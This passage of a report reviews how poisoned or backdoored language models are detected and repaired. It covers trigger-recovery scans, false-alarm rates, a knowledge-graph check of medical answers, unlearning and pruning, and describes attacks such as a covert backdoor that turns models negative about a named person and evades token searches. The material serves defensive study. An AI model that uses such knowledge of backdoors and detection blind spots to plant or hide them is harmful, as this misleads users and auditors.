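Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters. It flagged all 84 poisoned models of that size, and the paper's precision figures imply that it identified the right flaw in 81 of them. It also flagged two of 27 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. With so few clean models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. An earlier scanner, BAIT, which compares the wording of the continuations instead of their structure, flagged 19 of the same 27 clean models.

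CodeScan's false-alarm rate of 7.4% matters a great deal if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a download site are poisoned. CodeScan would flag those 10 and about 73 clean ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. A user therefore couldn't treat an alarm as proof of poisoning, but a scan takes about an hour on average, so they could look into each one.

The method would be hard to adapt to false facts. A clean model also gives the same answer every time someone asks for the capital of France, so consistency wouldn't be suspicious. Detection would then depend on the last check, which needs a judge that can identify the right answer and a user who asks about that fact.

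In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can recover an unknown trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The best method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they bring out the behaviour.

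The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because the researchers added the real trigger to the list of candidates. An auditor's random list might not include it, and a trigger made of several words wouldn't be in a list of single tokens. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger step by step never found it.

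The study doesn't give a single false-alarm rate, but it shows that a high rank can be misleading. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so ranking first didn't distinguish the trigger from them. Hughes and colleagues also measured how much each token weakens the link between the prompt and the parameters behind the normal behaviour. Filtering by this second measurement removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

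One attack in *ToxScreen* resembles quiet poisoning. It made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no planted word in the prompt. The attack succeeded in 55–100% of tests, depending on the model, while answers on other subjects stayed normal. An auditor searching through tokens finds nothing unless they already suspect the right person. Hughes and colleagues consider this attack the stealthiest in their collection.

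They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points, and suggest treating such a shift as a warning sign. But they measured it against a matched control, which an auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

Asking a model plain questions can reveal poisoning if the questions touch the right subject. In *Phantom Transfer*, when the questions were ones such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models as suspicious, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated audit, in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions also did much worse when the researchers made the planted preference depend on a trigger.

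### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The last chance to catch an error is when the model answers. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes a screen that compares medical answers with a knowledge graph. Suppose a model writes that mesna, the bladder drug, treats pain:

1. **Extract.** GPT-4 reads the answer and reduces each medical claim to a triplet, here *mesna, treats, pain*.
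2. **Embed.** A smaller model turns each part of the triplet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "lung cancer" ends up close to "lung carcinoma".
3. **Match.** The program finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, and prefers an exact match if there is one. The result here might be *mesna, may treat, pain*.
4. **Flag.** If the graph doesn't contain the matched triplet, the program flags the claim.

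Negated claims need an extra step because the graph lists almost only positive relations. To check "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program looks for the positive version in the graph, doesn't find it, and reverses the result, so the claim passes. But if the graph lacks a real interaction between two drugs, the false claim that they don't interact will also pass.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. These two figures determine the precision:

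precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

About four in five flagged passages were therefore harmful, which the supplement confirms (80.3%). The supplement also reports that the screen judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. All these figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and in that case the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

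Few real chatbots give harmful answers 71% of the time. If the screen flags the same shares of harmful and harmless passages elsewhere, its precision falls quickly as harmful passages become rarer:

| Share of passages that are harmful | Share of flags that are right | False alarms for each harmful passage caught |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (the test) | 80% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 15% | 6 |
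| 7% | 11% | 8 |
| 1% | 2% | 61 |

The 7% row is close to the rate of harmful answers at the smallest dose of vaccine misinformation. At that rate, the screen would catch 64 of the 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, but it would also flag 525 harmless ones. A hospital that sent every flagged answer to a doctor would be sending more than half of the chatbot's answers for review.

The F1 of 85.7% is also less impressive than it sounds, because harmful passages were so common in the test that a program that flagged every passage would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 83%.

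The screen's performance depends heavily on which facts the graph contains. Alber and colleagues used BIOS, a graph that software had compiled from research papers and abstracts. After removing synonyms, they had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They also tried UMLS, a US government collection that links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. It has few relations other than synonyms, so a program can't trace a path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example. With UMLS, the screen's recall rose to 94.5%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 92% of the harmless passages by the same calculation. Its F1 of 81.8% was lower than that of flagging every passage.

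The matching itself works well when the graph covers the subject. In a simulation with 100,000 triplets, some taken from the graph and others shuffled to make false claims, the F1 was 99.3%. Most of the mistakes on real passages probably come from gaps in the graph and from the extraction step. When triplets were extracted by hand instead of by GPT-4, the screen flagged about 22% of harmless passages, judging from the figures, though the mix of passages also seems to have been different.

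New treatments are a particular problem, because an older graph won't contain a correct statement about a drug approved last month. The triplets also can't express some quiet errors. The relations listed in the supplement, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", don't include doses, so an answer that names the right drug at ten times the right dose would pass.

The NSA and its partners suggest asking several different models and accepting the answer they agree on, a check that needs no graph. This helps if the poison reached only some of the models. But models from different companies often learn from the same web pages, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both completed the garbled 1959 passage with "vegetative electron microscopy".

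### Removing, correcting and unlearning

Once a developer has found an error, the most reliable repair is to remove the false text and train again without it. The clean models and matched controls in the earlier experiments show the result of complete removal. Retraining costs little for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, but repeating the pretraining of a large model to correct one wrong accounting rule would be too expensive to justify. A developer who saved a copy of the model before it was trained on the faulty batch can restart from that copy, if the provenance records show when the batch was used.

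Filters rarely remove every poisoned document, because the false claim may appear in many wordings. Removing some of them can still be enough when true statements compete with the false one. If 40 documents define dysgeusia correctly and 10 wrongly, a filter that finds six of the ten lowers the wrong share from 20% to 9%. A backdoor has no true statements competing with it, so partial removal may not be enough. A filter that removed 60% of 500 backdoor documents would leave 200, which is between the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments and the 250 that succeeded.

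The NSA and its partners also recommend adding true text to "outnumber" the poison, and note that this works only during training. The added text has to be about the altered fact. Lowering the share of wrong definitions of dysgeusia from 20% to 5% would take 150 more correct ones, which may be more than anyone has written for such a rare term. Clarke and colleagues found an exception to the advice, in which clean examples of the same task made their triggered poison stronger.

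Correcting a finished model with further training on true statements takes much less computation than retraining it from scratch. But it can restore the direct answer without repairing the decisions that depend on it, as in Tian and Rizoiu's capital game. Until the model is repaired, a developer can put the correct fact in the prompt, which stopped the false arrest claims in their bushfire test.

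Unlearning is an attempt to remove the falsehood from the model's parameters without retraining from scratch. A common method reverses ordinary training on the chosen text, making it less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. For the dysgeusia example, this would lower the probability of "smell" after "Dysgeusia is a disorder of". It wouldn't teach the model that the right word is "taste", and if the model never learned that well, another wrong word may become more probable. The developer also has to know which statement to unlearn. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested unlearning on a planted factual error, so there is no good basis for estimating how well it would work.

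Of the repairs those experiments tested, pruning is the closest to unlearning. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor might occupy a small part of a model, so deleting parameters would remove it without much harm to general ability. This partly worked for backdoors that stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the backdoors' success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their MMLU score.

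Pruning didn't work for backdoors that made a model's tone negative. Deleting half of the models' components lowered the backdoors' success rate from 46% to 26%, but the models' MMLU scores fell from 58% to 44%. With 90% deleted, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, and the backdoors succeeded 61–81% of the time. No one appears to have tried pruning to remove a false fact, and Peng's finding that pruned models are easier to poison is a reason to be careful with it.
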